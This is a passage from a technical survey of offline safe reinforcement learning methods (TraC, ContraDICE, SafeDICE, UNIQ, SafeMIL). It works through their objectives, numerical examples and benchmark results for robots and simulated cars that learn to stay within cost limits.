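The obvious alternative is to maximise the log-likelihood of desirable runs minus that of undesirable runs. That objective has no upper bound, and it pushes down the log-likelihood of an undesirable run equally hard however low it already is.

In TraC, the push against an undesirable run is proportional to σ(ψ), which shrinks as the run becomes less likely:

| Score of the undesirable run | Push under TraC | Push when subtracting log-likelihoods |
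|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 1 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 1 |

Once a bad run's score falls to −5, it hardly affects training, and the runs that the policy still misclassifies have the most influence. The weight on a desirable run, 1 − σ(ψ), also shrinks as its score rises.

The sigmoid doesn't identify which steps in a run are to blame, however. All steps of a run get the same push, apart from the discount. TraC relies on harmless steps appearing in both sets, so that their pushes partly cancel. The discount also gives late steps in long runs very little weight. With γ at 0.99, the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run get 63 per cent of the weight, and if the robot enters a hazard at step 600, that step has 0.24 per cent of the weight of the first step.

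TraC also doesn't always classify complete runs. Gong and colleagues used segments covering three quarters of a run in Safety-Gymnasium and one quarter in MetaDrive, because full runs can be too long to train on well. Each segment probably takes the label of its run, in which case a segment with no violation can count as undesirable because the car crashed elsewhere in the drive.

### Rare accidents and the balance between the sets

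Two further weights, λ_d and λ_u, balance the desirable set against the undesirable set. (They are not Lagrange multipliers.) They add up to 1 and satisfy

λ_d N_d / (λ_u N_u) = η

where N_d and N_u are the numbers of runs in the two sets. TraC borrows this rule from KTO, a method for training language models on examples marked good or bad. With η at 0.25, the setting for two of the three suites, the undesirable set has 80 per cent of the total weight, however few runs it contains.

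This can make the policy too cautious when the label depends on luck. In the earlier example, a robot either goes slowly for a return of 10 or goes fast for a return of 20, with a one in ten chance of an accident that has a cost of 300. Suppose the dataset has 500 runs of each kind. With x = 50 and y = 0, the desirable set contains the 450 fast runs without an accident and 25 slow runs, and the undesirable set contains the 50 accidents. Each accident then counts 38 times as much as a desirable run, before the return weights are applied. With α at 0.2, the policy that minimises TraC's loss goes fast in fewer than one run in a thousand. It is safe, but its return is about 10, while the best feasible policy gets 16.

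The result is almost the same if only one fast run in a hundred ends in an accident. Always going fast would then have an expected cost of 3, well within the limit of 18, and a return of 20. But the balancing rule again gives the five remaining accidents 80 per cent of the total weight, so the robot still goes slowly. TraC is too cautious here because it discards the frequency of accidents, which the expected cost depends on. Like SIM, it never checks the policy's average cost against the limit.

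### Results on DSRL

Gong and colleagues tested TraC on all 38 DSRL tasks with three cost limits, three training runs and 20 test episodes. The table shows normalised reward, with normalised cost in brackets. The last row shows the number of tasks in the paper's full results with an average normalised cost below 1.

| Suite | TraC | Cloning safe runs | Constrained Decision Transformer | BCQ-Lagrangian |
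|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.40 (0.92) | 0.34 (0.75) | 0.54 (1.06) | 0.50 (3.29) |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.61 (0.52) | 0.52 (0.82) | 0.68 (1.04) | 0.74 (3.11) |
| MetaDrive | 0.53 (0.55) | 0.18 (0.58) | 0.42 (0.80) | 0.54 (2.05) |
| Safe tasks out of 38 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 8 |

BCQ-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to BCQ, an offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to actions found in the data. It earned high rewards but exceeded the cost limit on 30 tasks. An offline agent cannot measure the cost of new runs, so the multiplier has to be adjusted using an estimate of the policy's cost. As shown earlier, Lagrangian methods are weak when they rely on such estimates. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe these estimates as highly unstable and say that offline Lagrangian methods tend to oscillate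 or settle on policies with almost no reward.

The constrained Decision Transformer, or CDT, predicts each action from the return and the cost still to come. Its cost was much closer to the limit than BCQ-Lagrangian's but slightly exceeded the limit in two suites. Its average reward on MetaDrive overstates its performance, because two unsafe tasks contributed much of the total. On the safe tasks alone, the average was 0.29.

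The most informative comparison is with cloning only the safe runs, which already met the cost limit on average in all three suites. TraC's advantage over it is therefore mainly in reward, which was higher by 0.06 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.09 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.35 in MetaDrive. TraC's cost was lower in Bullet-Safety-Gym, about equal in MetaDrive and higher in Safety-Gymnasium.

TraC was safe on three more tasks overall, but it was less safe on some. On a task that gives a simulated cheetah a speed limit, cloning safe runs had a reward of 0.88 and a normalised cost of 0.54, where 1 is the most cost allowed. TraC raised the reward to 0.96 and the cost to 2.5. On a similar task with a swimming robot, the cost rose from 1.07 to 3.21.

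How well plain cloning works also depends on the tasks and limits. It exceeded the limit on MetaDrive in the smaller comparison by Liu and colleagues. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared six methods, including cloning safe runs, and reports that only its own method satisfied the constraints consistently in all three suites.

The large gain on MetaDrive is less certain than it looks in the table. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a reward of 0.35 and a cost of 0.05 for TraC there, instead of 0.53 and 0.55. Its baseline results come partly from the DSRL implementation and partly from the methods' official code, which doesn't explain the difference. With the lower reward, TraC's gain over cloning safe runs falls from 0.35 to 0.17.

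### Which parts of TraC matter

The baseline clones every safe run, whereas TraC imitates only the more rewarding ones. Some of TraC's gain could therefore come from choosing better runs to imitate, rather than from learning from the undesirable ones. The cleanest test would be to clone only the top x per cent of safe runs by reward, but the paper doesn't include it.

The closest substitute is an experiment on three tasks in which Gong and colleagues trained TraC on one set at a time. With only desirable runs, it earned high rewards with fairly low cost. With only undesirable runs, rewards were usually very low, and cost was very high on one task, in which a four-legged ant circles inside a boundary. Hoang and colleagues' second proposition describes the same failure. Using both sets gave the best results. The desirable runs evidently account for most of the performance. The undesirable ones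 improve it further, but three tasks are too few to measure well by how much.

Cloning the whole dataset before the main training was essential. The cloned policy serves as both the starting point and the reference policy. Without it, the average reward on Bullet-Safety-Gym fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and the average cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. The ant in the circling task earned no reward and incurred no cost, while a drone in the running task incurred a cost 6.5 times the limit.

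A second experiment helps separate the two roles. Gong and colleagues replaced the reference policy with a uniform one, which treats all actions as equally likely. The average reward stayed at 0.61, but the average cost rose to 0.99. Nearly all of the increase came from the ant's circling task, where the cost rose from 0.98 to 4.73. Over the other seven tasks, the average cost was 0.45 with either reference. Gong and colleagues don't specify whether the policy still started from the clone in this experiment. If it did, the starting point matters far more than the reference policy on most tasks. That would weaken the case for the regret-based derivation, in which the reference policy is central.

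The paper's explanation of η has a problem too. On three tasks, reward generally fell as η rose from 0.25 to 2. Gong and colleagues say this happened because desirable runs got less weight, but under their formula a higher η gives those runs more weight. Either the formula is inverted, or giving more weight to bad runs raised the reward, which would be surprising.

TraC's other settings, including x, y, α and the segment length, also differ between the suites. Gong and colleagues could try out different values in a simulator, so TraC's results may be somewhat optimistic for users without one, such as a hospital that has only old records.

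### Offline methods since TraC

Su and colleagues made the most direct later comparison, testing their method, B2R, on the same 38 tasks with three cost limits.

| Suite | TraC, original results | TraC, as listed by Su and colleagues | B2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.40 (0.92) | 0.40 (0.92) | 0.42 (0.73) |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.61 (0.52) | 0.61 (0.52) | 0.62 (0.50) |
| MetaDrive | 0.53 (0.55) | 0.35 (0.05) | 0.72 (0.62) |

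B2R was safe on 35 tasks, one more than TraC in its original results. Its lead is small except on MetaDrive. B2R discards every run over the limit, adjusts the recorded budgets of the rest, and trains a Decision Transformer on them. If the limit is 20 and a run had a total cost of 8, B2R relabels the run as starting with a budget of 20 and ending with 12 left. Every safe run then becomes an example of how to act when the budget is 20, whereas CDT learns that mainly from the few runs with a total cost of almost exactly 20. These results suggest that making better use of safe runs can work at least as well as learning from unsafe ones.

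More recent rankings often leave TraC out. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, counts 36 safe tasks for its own method, SDGD, 27 for FISOR, 21 for CAPS, 20 for CCAC and 16 for CDT. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) classes CAPS and CCAC as soft-constraint methods and FISOR as a hard-constraint method, which tries to keep the agent in states from which it can avoid all violations.

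SDGD's 36 safe tasks can't be compared directly with TraC's 34. CDT's normalised cost in one button-pressing task was 7.05 in the SDGD comparison but 1.6 in TraC's, which suggests that the newer SDGD test used much tighter limits. A tighter limit also gives TraC fewer runs to imitate. Without a test of TraC under those limits, we don't know how it compares with the methods of 2026.

#### Selecting whole runs

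Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, give the best evidence so far that complete runs are the right unit for sorting. On 15 DSRL tasks, cloning the safe runs met the cost limit on 12, while cloning safe segments met it on only two. They also tried keeping all the data and giving more weight to safer single steps. Even with exact costs, this left the simulated cheetah with a cost as high as 235 against a limit of 20, though some versions did meet the limit on one of the navigation tasks. They argue that avoiding a hazard takes several coordinated steps, and that reweighting the steps one by one breaks up the manoeuvre.

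Their own method needs much less information than TraC. It learns to score runs from comparisons of short clips, in which a labeller says only which clip looks safer. It then sets a cut-off score using labels that show whether each of 200 randomly chosen runs exceeded the limit. When these labels allow it, the method certifies that at most 25 per cent of the selected runs are unsafe, with at most a 10 per cent chance of issuing a false certificate. It issued certificates on four of the 15 tasks and made a cautious, uncertified selection on the others. The cloned policies met the limit on 12 tasks, as many as when every run was labelled.

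The certificate covers only the training data. Haroon and Fleming measure the policy's cost but don't guarantee it. Clean data also helped other learners. CDT exceeded the cost limit on eight navigation and button-pressing tasks, even with its target cost set to a fifth of the limit, but retraining it on a certified selection made it safe.

#### Prices and budgets return

Other recent work uses tools that TraC was designed to avoid. Chemingui and colleagues keep the Lagrange multiplier but restrict it to a few fixed values. During training, a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option works best, chooses among these values, so the method doesn't need a separate estimate of the policy's cost at each round. Two values were enough for strong results on DSRL, and using more than five added little benefit. The researchers report that the method also stays safe under small cost limits.

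PReSa, the follow-up to TraC, learns reward from pairwise preferences and safety from yes-or-no labels on segments. It also brings back a multiplier to balance the two.

Kumar, who worked on TraC, later took a different approach in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026). The method gives the agent a running budget and estimates the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve after each action. If the limit is 18 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 6, it has 12 left, so the method rules out an action whose lowest estimated future cost is 15. Unlike the penalty in ALGD, this check takes past cost into account. Subtracting past cost from the limit is enough only in a deterministic environment, and the method tracks a different quantity when outcomes are random.

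They report that the method matches or beats earlier ones on DSRL and on a navigation task built from ship records in the Singapore Strait. Like TraC, it separates safety from reward without a multiplier, but it depends on estimates of future cost at every step. An error in those estimates can rule out a safe action or allow a dangerous one, whereas TraC's labels use only the recorded total.

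## ContraDICE: matching expert data while moving away from bad data

TraC can sort runs only if the dataset records their rewards and costs. ContraDICE doesn't need this information because it starts with runs that somebody has already sorted. In *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) designed it for an agent with three fixed datasets: a few expert runs, some bad runs and a large set of unlabelled runs. Three of the four researchers had also developed SIM. "DICE" stands for distribution correction estimation, a family of methods that reweight the steps in existing data to match a target occupancy measure.

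### The objective

Let d be the policy's occupancy measure, G that of the expert data and B that of the bad data. ContraDICE aims to

minimise KL(d‖G) − α KL(d‖B)

The first term pulls the policy towards the expert data, and the second pushes it away from the bad data with a strength set by α. Unlike in SIM, the expert data give the policy a definite target.

Subtracting a divergence could make the problem much harder. Each KL divergence is convex in d, which means that it has no local minimum apart from the global one, but the difference between two convex functions need not be convex. Writing out the logarithms shows what happens here:

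KL(d‖G) − α KL(d‖B) = Σ d ln d − Σ d ln G − α Σ d ln d + α Σ d ln B
= (1 − α) Σ d ln d + Σ d (α ln B − ln G)

The function d ln d is convex and the last sum is linear in d, so the whole objective is convex when 1 − α isn't negative, that is, for α up to 1. (The proof in the paper's appendix leaves out the logarithms of G and B, but the sum is linear either way.) The cancellation is specific to KL divergence. Hoang and colleagues note that with other common divergences, the objective can be nonconvex even when α is below 1.

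Moving away from the bad data takes the policy past the expert, as in a small example where a robot makes a single choice between left and right. The expert goes left 60 per cent of the time and the bad runs go left 40 per cent of the time. At α = 0, the best policy matches the expert. It goes left 77 per cent of the time at α = 0.5 and 97 per cent at α = 0.8. At α = 1, only the linear part of the objective remains, so the best policy always goes left.

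When α is above 1, the objective becomes concave and can have several local minima. In the example with α = 2, always going left scores −1.32, which is the best result because lower is better. Always going right scores −0.11, and an even mix scores −0.02. But a policy that starts out going left less than about 23 per cent of the time improves its score by going right more often, so it ends up always going right.

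A convex objective can still fail to give a sensible answer. If the policy visits a pair that no bad run contains, KL(d‖B) is infinite. If the expert data contain that pair, the objective falls to minus infinity, and all policies that ever visit the pair score equally well. The practical algorithm avoids this because it estimates frequencies with classifiers, whose outputs stay finite.

### From the objective to a policy

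Let U be the occupancy measure of the pooled data, which combine the expert runs with the unlabelled ones. ContraDICE first trains two discriminators. One separates expert data from the pool and the other separates bad data from the pool, which gives estimates of the ratios G/U and B/U. It combines them into a correction term for each state-action pair,

Ψ = ln(G/U) − α ln(B/U)

and turns the correction into a weight,

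w = exp(Ψ/(1 − α))

If any step could follow any other, the best d would be exactly each pair's share of the pool times w, rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose α is 0.5 and a pair is twice as common in the expert data as in the pool, but half as common in the bad data. Then Ψ = ln 2 − 0.5 ln 0.5 = 1.5 ln 2. Dividing by 0.5 gives 3 ln 2, so the weight is 2³, or 8. A pair that is half as common in the expert data and twice as common in the bad data has a weight of 1/8. A pair that is twice as common in both has a weight of 2 at any α below 1, so the bad data doesn't lower the weight of steps that good and bad runs share.

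| α | Pair typical of expert data | Pair typical of bad data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1/2.8 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 0.8 | 512 | 1/512 |
| 0.9 | 524,288 | 1/524,288 |

The contrast and the effect of classifier errors both grow very quickly as α approaches 1. Overestimating G/U by 10 per cent raises the weight by 21 per cent at α = 0.5 and by 61 per cent at α = 0.8. If α exceeds 1, the exponent changes sign, so the formula would favour the bad pairs.

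The weights alone don't give a policy, because the agent can reach a good state only through the states before it. Lagrange multipliers handle this. They enforce the environment's dynamics, not a limit on cost, and they lead to a Q-function, where Q(s, a) estimates the long-run value of taking action a in state s. The exact objective for Q contains an exponential that can make training unstable, so Hoang and colleagues replace it with a straight-line lower bound. They then minimise

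(1 − γ) E_start[V(s)] − E_U[w (Q(s, a) − γV(s′))] + ½ E_U[(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))²]

Here s′ is the next state and E_start averages over starting states. V(s) is a soft maximum of the Q-values in state s, which a separate update estimates. With V fixed, the objective is lowest when

Q(s, a) = w + γE[V(s′)]

This is the usual equation for Q-learning, with the weight w in place of the reward. The pairs in the example therefore have rewards of 8 and 0.125. Even the worst step has a small positive reward, and an action with a low weight can still have a high Q-value if it leads to states with high weights.

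Hoang and colleagues add the squared term for stability, but the simplified objective, which they prove is convex, also needs it to have a minimum. Without the term, adding a constant k to every Q-value would change the objective by (1 − γ)k(1 − W), where W is the average weight over the pool. With perfect classifiers, W exceeds 1 whenever α is above zero and the expert and bad data differ, so training could lower the objective without limit by raising all Q-values together.

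The last step clones the pooled data with more weight on actions that have high Q-values:

maximise E_U[e^(Q(s, a)/β) ln π(a|s)]

If two actions are equally common in a state and have Q-values of 10 and 20, the policy chooses the better one 66 per cent of the time with a β of 15 and 88 per cent of the time with a β of 5.

The usual version of this step weights actions by e^((Q − V)/β). Hoang and colleagues prove that dropping V gives the same best policy, since V(s) is the same for every action in a state. The proof assumes that the policy can match the ideal probabilities in every state. A real network has to compromise between states, and dropping V makes it favour states with high values. With β at 15, a state whose V is 30 higher counts 7.4 times as much. In their tests, the Q-only version did better and was more stable. They attribute this to its using one network instead of two, but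 the emphasis on high-value states could also have contributed.

In the main text, the classifiers take state-action pairs as input, but in the full pseudocode in the appendix, they take only the next state. Two actions that lead to the same next state would then have the same weight, even if one used dangerous force.

### Tests on 18 datasets

The experiments used nine simulated tasks from D4RL, a standard benchmark for learning from fixed data. In four tasks a robot runs or walks, in four a robotic hand handles objects such as a pen or a hammer, and in one a robot arm works in a kitchen. Each task had two datasets with different low-quality data, for a total of 18.

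The expert set always contained one run. The bad set contained ten runs for the locomotion tasks and 25 for the others. The unlabelled set contained all the low-quality data plus 30 expert runs for locomotion, 100 for the hand tasks and one for the kitchen. Most of the expert data was therefore usually unlabelled, and the bad runs came from the same source as most of the unlabelled runs.

Scores are averages over five training runs, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the benchmark's reference expert gets 100. ReCOIL is an earlier method that learns from expert and unlabelled data. SafeDICE, which the next section covers, learns from bad and unlabelled data.

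| Tasks | ContraDICE | ContraDICE without bad data | ReCOIL | SafeDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (8 datasets) | 100 | 85 | 54 | 38 |
| Robotic hand (8 datasets) | 99 | 84 | 61 | 5 |
| Kitchen (2 datasets) | 51 | 33 | 50 | 2 |
| All 18 | 94.1 | 78.8 | 56.6 | 19.5 |

ContraDICE had the highest score on 17 of the 18 datasets, and ReCOIL scored slightly higher on the other, one of the kitchen datasets. A version of ContraDICE that used no bad data was already 22 points ahead of ReCOIL, so bad data accounts for less than half of the full method's lead. The comparison with SafeDICE is also uneven because SafeDICE had no labelled expert run.

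Having expert, bad and unlabelled runs was not enough by itself. Hoang and colleagues adapted an older method, DWBC, to use the same three datasets, and it averaged only 9.2. Cloning the single expert run averaged 2.9, while cloning the unlabelled data averaged 26.4.

Hoang and colleagues used separate values of α (0.2 to 0.8) and β (3 to 30) for each dataset, which may have raised ContraDICE's scores. On the hopping robot with random data, the score was 7.9 at β = 10, 20.4 at 15, 67.4 at 20 and 94.4 at 30, although they say that β needs little tuning. As with TraC, users without a simulator couldn't tune the settings this way.

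### How much the bad runs add

The comparison with the α = 0 version, which ignores the bad data, gives the clearest evidence of their value. Using the bad data raised the score on all 18 datasets, by 15 points on average, but the gain was below 10 points on 11 of them, and five accounted for about two thirds of the total gain. The largest gain was on a task in which the hand moves a ball to a target, where the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1.

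It is less clear why the bad runs helped. In these tests, the pool mixes expert runs with runs of the same kind as the bad set. If a tenth of the pooled steps come from experts, and a pair is four times as common in the expert data as in the pool, it must be two thirds as common in the bad data as in the pool. A perfect classifier for the expert data would therefore already reveal which pairs are typical of the bad data. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to find likely unsafe pairs without any labelled unsafe runs.

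With perfect classifiers, then, the bad runs would widen the gaps between the weights, as in the table of α values, but wouldn't change the ranking of the pairs. The measured gain could come from these wider gaps or from better estimates, since a classifier trained on a single expert run is far from perfect. Running the α = 0 version with its weights squared or cubed would help separate the two explanations. The bad runs would be more informative in a pool with many kinds of behaviour, where being unlike the expert doesn't always mean being bad.

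Hoang and colleagues also varied the size of the bad set on the locomotion and hand tasks. ContraDICE still did well with a single bad run, and ten were enough for it to reach its best performance on every task. Without any bad runs, it needed three to five expert runs to reach its peak. From this they estimate that two to five bad runs are worth about one expert run. This estimate is rough and can't hold for larger bad sets, because bad runs beyond the first ten brought no improvement.

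Bad data seem to matter most when expert runs are scarce. With larger expert sets, ILID, which discards data unconnected to expert behaviour, could beat the version of ContraDICE that uses no bad data on the locomotion tasks. Hoang and colleagues attribute this to ContraDICE's final cloning step, which uses the whole pool and may give poor steps high weights.

In the test of α, performance varied across values from 0 to 0.9 but stayed good over a broad range. The original formula no longer works for values of 1 and above, so the test used exp(Ψ) as the weight there, and the results were poor. These results don't isolate the effect of pushing harder away from bad data, because the change of formula reduced the contrast between good and bad pairs as α rose. In the earlier example, exp(Ψ) gives the expert-like pair a weight of only 4 at α = 1, compared with 8 under the original formula at α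 = 0.5.

### What this means for a cost limit

"Bad" in these experiments means unskilled. The bad runs came from random or partly trained policies, from people's demonstrations of the hand tasks, and from policies trained to copy people. The scores measure task performance, not cost, and none of the experiments, including those in the appendix, test whether ContraDICE can keep an agent within a cost limit. The abstract of a later version, *DualCOIL*, reports results on standard imitation benchmarks and does not mention cost. *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025), by three of the same researchers, studies learning from bad runs when there are no expert runs.

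The objective does not include c_max. A user could apply the limit when sorting the runs, as SIM and TraC do, but the result would depend heavily on why the bad runs are bad. Suppose the limit is 25 hazard steps per 1,000-step run, and the expert averages 10. The table shows the average that ContraDICE would aim for at α = 0.5 if the environment allowed any mix of steps.

| Type of bad run | Hazard steps in expert runs | Hazard steps in bad runs | Hazard steps in the target |
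|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 60 | 1.6 |
| Timid | 10 | 2 | 48 |

If the bad runs are reckless, the policy becomes safer than the expert, though it may earn less reward. If they are timid runs that earned too little reward, the policy becomes less cautious and reaches nearly twice the limit, even though every demonstration may have been within it. Similarly, a robot trained to move away from slow runs could exceed its speed limit. The good and bad sets in SIM and TraC can mix both kinds of failure, so the labelling rule alone doesn't determine which way ContraDICE would move.

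Seo and colleagues criticise methods that match how often a safe demonstrator does something, because the policy will be slow if the demonstrator is. Their DexDICE uses the safe runs only to decide which state-action pairs are allowed. Within that region, it matches a second set of runs that earned high rewards but may be unsafe. With ten labelled runs of each kind, DexDICE kept average cost within the limit on 31 of the 38 DSRL tasks. A variant that matched both sets by adding their divergences, with the safe runs as its reference data, did so on 32. But DexDICE earned more reward in all three suites: 0.37 against 0.27 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.59 against 0.46 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.50 against 0.33 in MetaDrive.

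These results suggest that restricting where the policy may go can preserve more reward than matching frequencies. They don't show how ContraDICE would perform, because the main comparison doesn't include it and it subtracts a term for divergence from bad runs instead of adding one for divergence from safe runs.

*Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (Poole and Lee, 2026) provides more direct evidence that negative labels can reduce cost. It adds good and bad labels on single actions to four imitation methods, including ReCOIL. The policy receives a penalty proportional to the probability it assigns to an action labelled bad. This penalty is bounded, like the earlier choice φ(x) = e^x. Poole and Lee report cost reductions of up to 98 per cent, without a loss of task performance, on modified Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 10 to 50 expert runs and 50 imperfect ones.

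However, their labels contain much more information than ContraDICE's labels on whole runs. In the navigation task, a person watched replays and marked behaviour as good or bad within a 600-millisecond window. In the locomotion tasks, the labels came from recorded breaches of the speed limit.

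## Learning from unsafe demonstrations when costs are not recorded

A company that develops self-driving cars might have a few dozen recordings of crashes and red-light violations, plus thousands of ordinary drives that nobody has reviewed. None of the recordings include rewards or costs. An agent that learns from them has only a small set of non-preferred demonstrations, each of which people marked as unsafe as a whole, and a large unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe runs. ContraDICE has more information because it also receives expert runs, and so did SIM in its unknown-cost test, where every run had a yes-or-no label.

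Researchers have developed at least four methods for this situation: SafeDICE, UNIQ, SafeMIL and OSIL. All four depend on unsafe behaviour being more common in the marked runs than in the unlabelled ones.

### Which steps are to blame

A label on a whole run doesn't identify the few harmful steps among the many harmless ones. An agent that avoided everything in unsafe runs of the Goal task would also avoid driving towards goals.

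Comparing the two datasets helps identify which steps make a run unsafe. The table shows hypothetical shares for three kinds of step when half of the unlabelled runs are safe.

| Step | Share of unsafe runs | Share of unlabelled runs | Share of the safe half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into a hazard zone | 6% | 3.5% | 1% |
| Swerving around a zone | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Approaching a goal | 2% | 2% | 2% |

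The agent can estimate only the two middle columns, but they are enough to show that approaching a goal is unrelated to safety. However, the comparison doesn't prove that a behavior is harmful. If the unsafe runs happened to contain more left turns than the others, left turns would look dangerous too.

### Subtracting the unsafe part

SafeDICE, which Jang and colleagues presented in 2023, tries to recover the last column of the table. Let N, U and S be the occupancy measures of the marked unsafe data, the unlabelled data and the safe part of the unlabelled data. If a share q of the unlabelled data is unsafe in the same way as the marked runs, then

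U = qN + (1 − q)S, and so S = (U − qN)/(1 − q)

With q at 0.5, the share of hazard steps in the safe part is (3.5 − 3)/0.5, or 1 per cent, which matches the table. In practice, a discriminator estimates the ratio N/U, and SafeDICE calculates S/U from it. S/U is 0.29 for driving into a hazard, 1.67 for swerving and 1 for approaching a goal. SafeDICE then corrects for the environment's dynamics and clones the behaviour in the unlabelled data, using weights based on these ratios.

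The estimated share of hazard steps depends on q. Setting q to 0.3 raises the estimate to 2.4 per cent, so the policy would learn too much unsafe behaviour. Setting q to 0.6 gives −0.25 per cent, which is impossible, and makes the logarithm in SafeDICE's formula undefined.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, object to another assumption, that every unlabelled run is either low-cost or high-cost. Suppose a third of the unlabelled runs have 60 hazard steps each, a third have 30 and a third have 10. If the marked runs also have 60, subtracting them leaves the other two groups, which average 20 steps per run. A policy that matched these two groups would exceed a limit of 18 steps.

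In their tests, SafeDICE performed much like cloning all the unlabelled data on most tasks, and they suggest that this assumption may be the reason. Their earlier experiments for *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) cast doubt on that explanation. The unlabelled set in those experiments contained only runs from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the data, so the assumption held, but SafeDICE still did little better than plain cloning overall. It halved the excess cost on a walking robot but increased it by more than half on a swimming robot. Estimation errors or a poor value of q could have caused this. The tests were also run by developers of competing methods.

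### Maximising the distance from unsafe data

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, argue that copying what remains after the subtraction is a mistake when nobody knows the quality of the unlabelled data. UNIQ instead trains the policy to be as different as possible from the unsafe runs. It chooses both a policy π and a reward function r to

minimise E_N[r(s, a)] − E_π[r(s, a)] − H(π) + ψ(r)

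The first two terms give low rewards to the unsafe data and high rewards to the policy's own behaviour. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, and ψ is a penalty that keeps the rewards from growing without limit. As in SIM, which the same researchers developed, the training is not adversarial.

This objective doesn't fully solve the problem of harmless steps, because every departure from the unsafe runs increases the distance, whether or not it makes the robot safer. With a simple quadratic penalty averaged over the unlabelled data, the best reward for a pair is (p − n)/u, where p, n and u are its shares of the policy's steps, the unsafe data and the unlabelled data. If the policy starts by matching the unlabelled data, driving into a hazard has a reward of (3.5 − 6)/3.5, or −0.71, and approaching a goal has a reward of zero. But if the policy then approaches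 goals half as often, the reward for approaching one becomes (1 − 2)/2, or −0.5, and training pushes the policy to approach goals even less.

UNIQ doesn't learn the reward separately. It builds on inverse Q-learning, an imitation method in which each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], with V(s) = ln Σ_a e^Q(s, a)

The best policy for a given Q chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q, so the only remaining problem is a minimisation over Q. Because the marked set is small, UNIQ uses the unlabelled data to calculate the average over unsafe data, weighting each pair by an estimate of N/U. It then trains the policy to imitate the unlabelled actions, weighting each by e^(Q − V).

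(The penalty given for the experiments, r − r², has the wrong shape for this. The theory requires a convex function, and with this one the objective falls without limit as rewards grow. The code presumably uses a different sign.)

Hoang and colleagues state that the result of training is independent of the quality of the unlabelled data. This may hold for an ideal Q-function, but not for the cloning step, which can only reweight the recorded actions. Suppose steering around a hazard has a Q-value 1 higher than driving through it. The ideal policy steers around it 73 per cent of the time. The cloned policy matches this if the recorded actions are evenly split between the two, but the figure falls to 40 per cent if only one recorded action in five steers around the hazard.

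Their experiments show this dependence clearly. They used 1,600 unsafe runs from unconstrained PPO and mixed in 1,600, 400 or 100 safe runs produced by SIM. The table gives the average cost, with the return in brackets. (The paper lists the three mixtures in the opposite order, but costs rise from level 1 to level 3, so level 3 must have the fewest safe runs.)

| Task | Safe share of unlabelled runs | Cloning everything | SafeDICE | UNIQ |
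|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 50% | 42.7 (26.8) | 36.3 (26.6) | 23.5 (20.7) |
| Point robot, goals | 6% | 51.0 (27.1) | 50.7 (27.1) | 40.6 (26.4) |
| Car, goals | 50% | 43.4 (32.0) | 36.4 (29.8) | 15.4 (21.0) |
| Car, goals | 6% | 56.2 (35.2) | 55.5 (35.1) | 53.1 (34.3) |
| Point robot, buttons | 50% | 92.9 (25.9) | 66.5 (23.0) | 12.2 (8.8) |
| Point robot, buttons | 6% | 130.9 (30.6) | 128.6 (30.3) | 55.5 (14.9) |
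| Car, buttons | 50% | 132.3 (14.1) | 116.2 (11.8) | 35.9 (2.3) |
| Car, buttons | 6% | 223.7 (24.8) | 232.5 (24.7) | 144.0 (14.0) |

UNIQ had the lowest cost in every comparison, including those with 20 per cent safe runs. But with 6 per cent safe runs, its cost was far above the common limit of 25 on every task. Its returns on the button tasks were also very low. Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding the unsafe actions left no high-return options. UNIQ's tendency to move away from harmless steps could also have contributed.

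In a separate test, UNIQ had a lower cost than a policy cloned only from the safe runs. Similarly, ContraDICE tends to go beyond the expert when it moves away from reckless runs. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that an unsafe run may contain good actions, and leave extracting them to future work.

### Comparing averages of many runs

SafeMIL learns a cost for each step. The name refers to multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of examples, called bags, not to single examples. Each bag in SafeMIL holds K runs or short segments of runs, all from the same dataset, rather than the steps of one run.

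A network ĉ(s, a) predicts a cost between 0 and 1 for each step. The score of a bag is the average predicted cost of its runs, and training minimises

−ln σ(score of an unsafe bag − score of an unlabelled bag)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Nobody tells the network which steps are unsafe. It can lower the loss only by giving high costs to steps that are more common in the unsafe data, because steps that are equally common in both sets add the same amount to both scores.

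Large bags help because short segments are often misleading. In the navigation experiments, each bag held 128 segments of ten steps. Given the shares of hazard steps in the first table, a segment from an unsafe run contains 0.6 hazard steps on average, compared with 0.35 for an unlabelled segment, so many segments of both kinds contain none. Over the 1,280 steps in a whole bag, an unsafe bag contains about 77 hazard steps and an unlabelled one about 45.

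SafeMIL then applies behaviour cloning to the unlabelled runs, weighting each by e^(−Ĉ(τ)/β), where Ĉ(τ) is the run's predicted cost. With β at 0.5, a run gets about a seventh of the weight of one whose predicted cost is 1 lower. This method needs no Lagrange multiplier or critic, but it doesn't enforce a cost limit.

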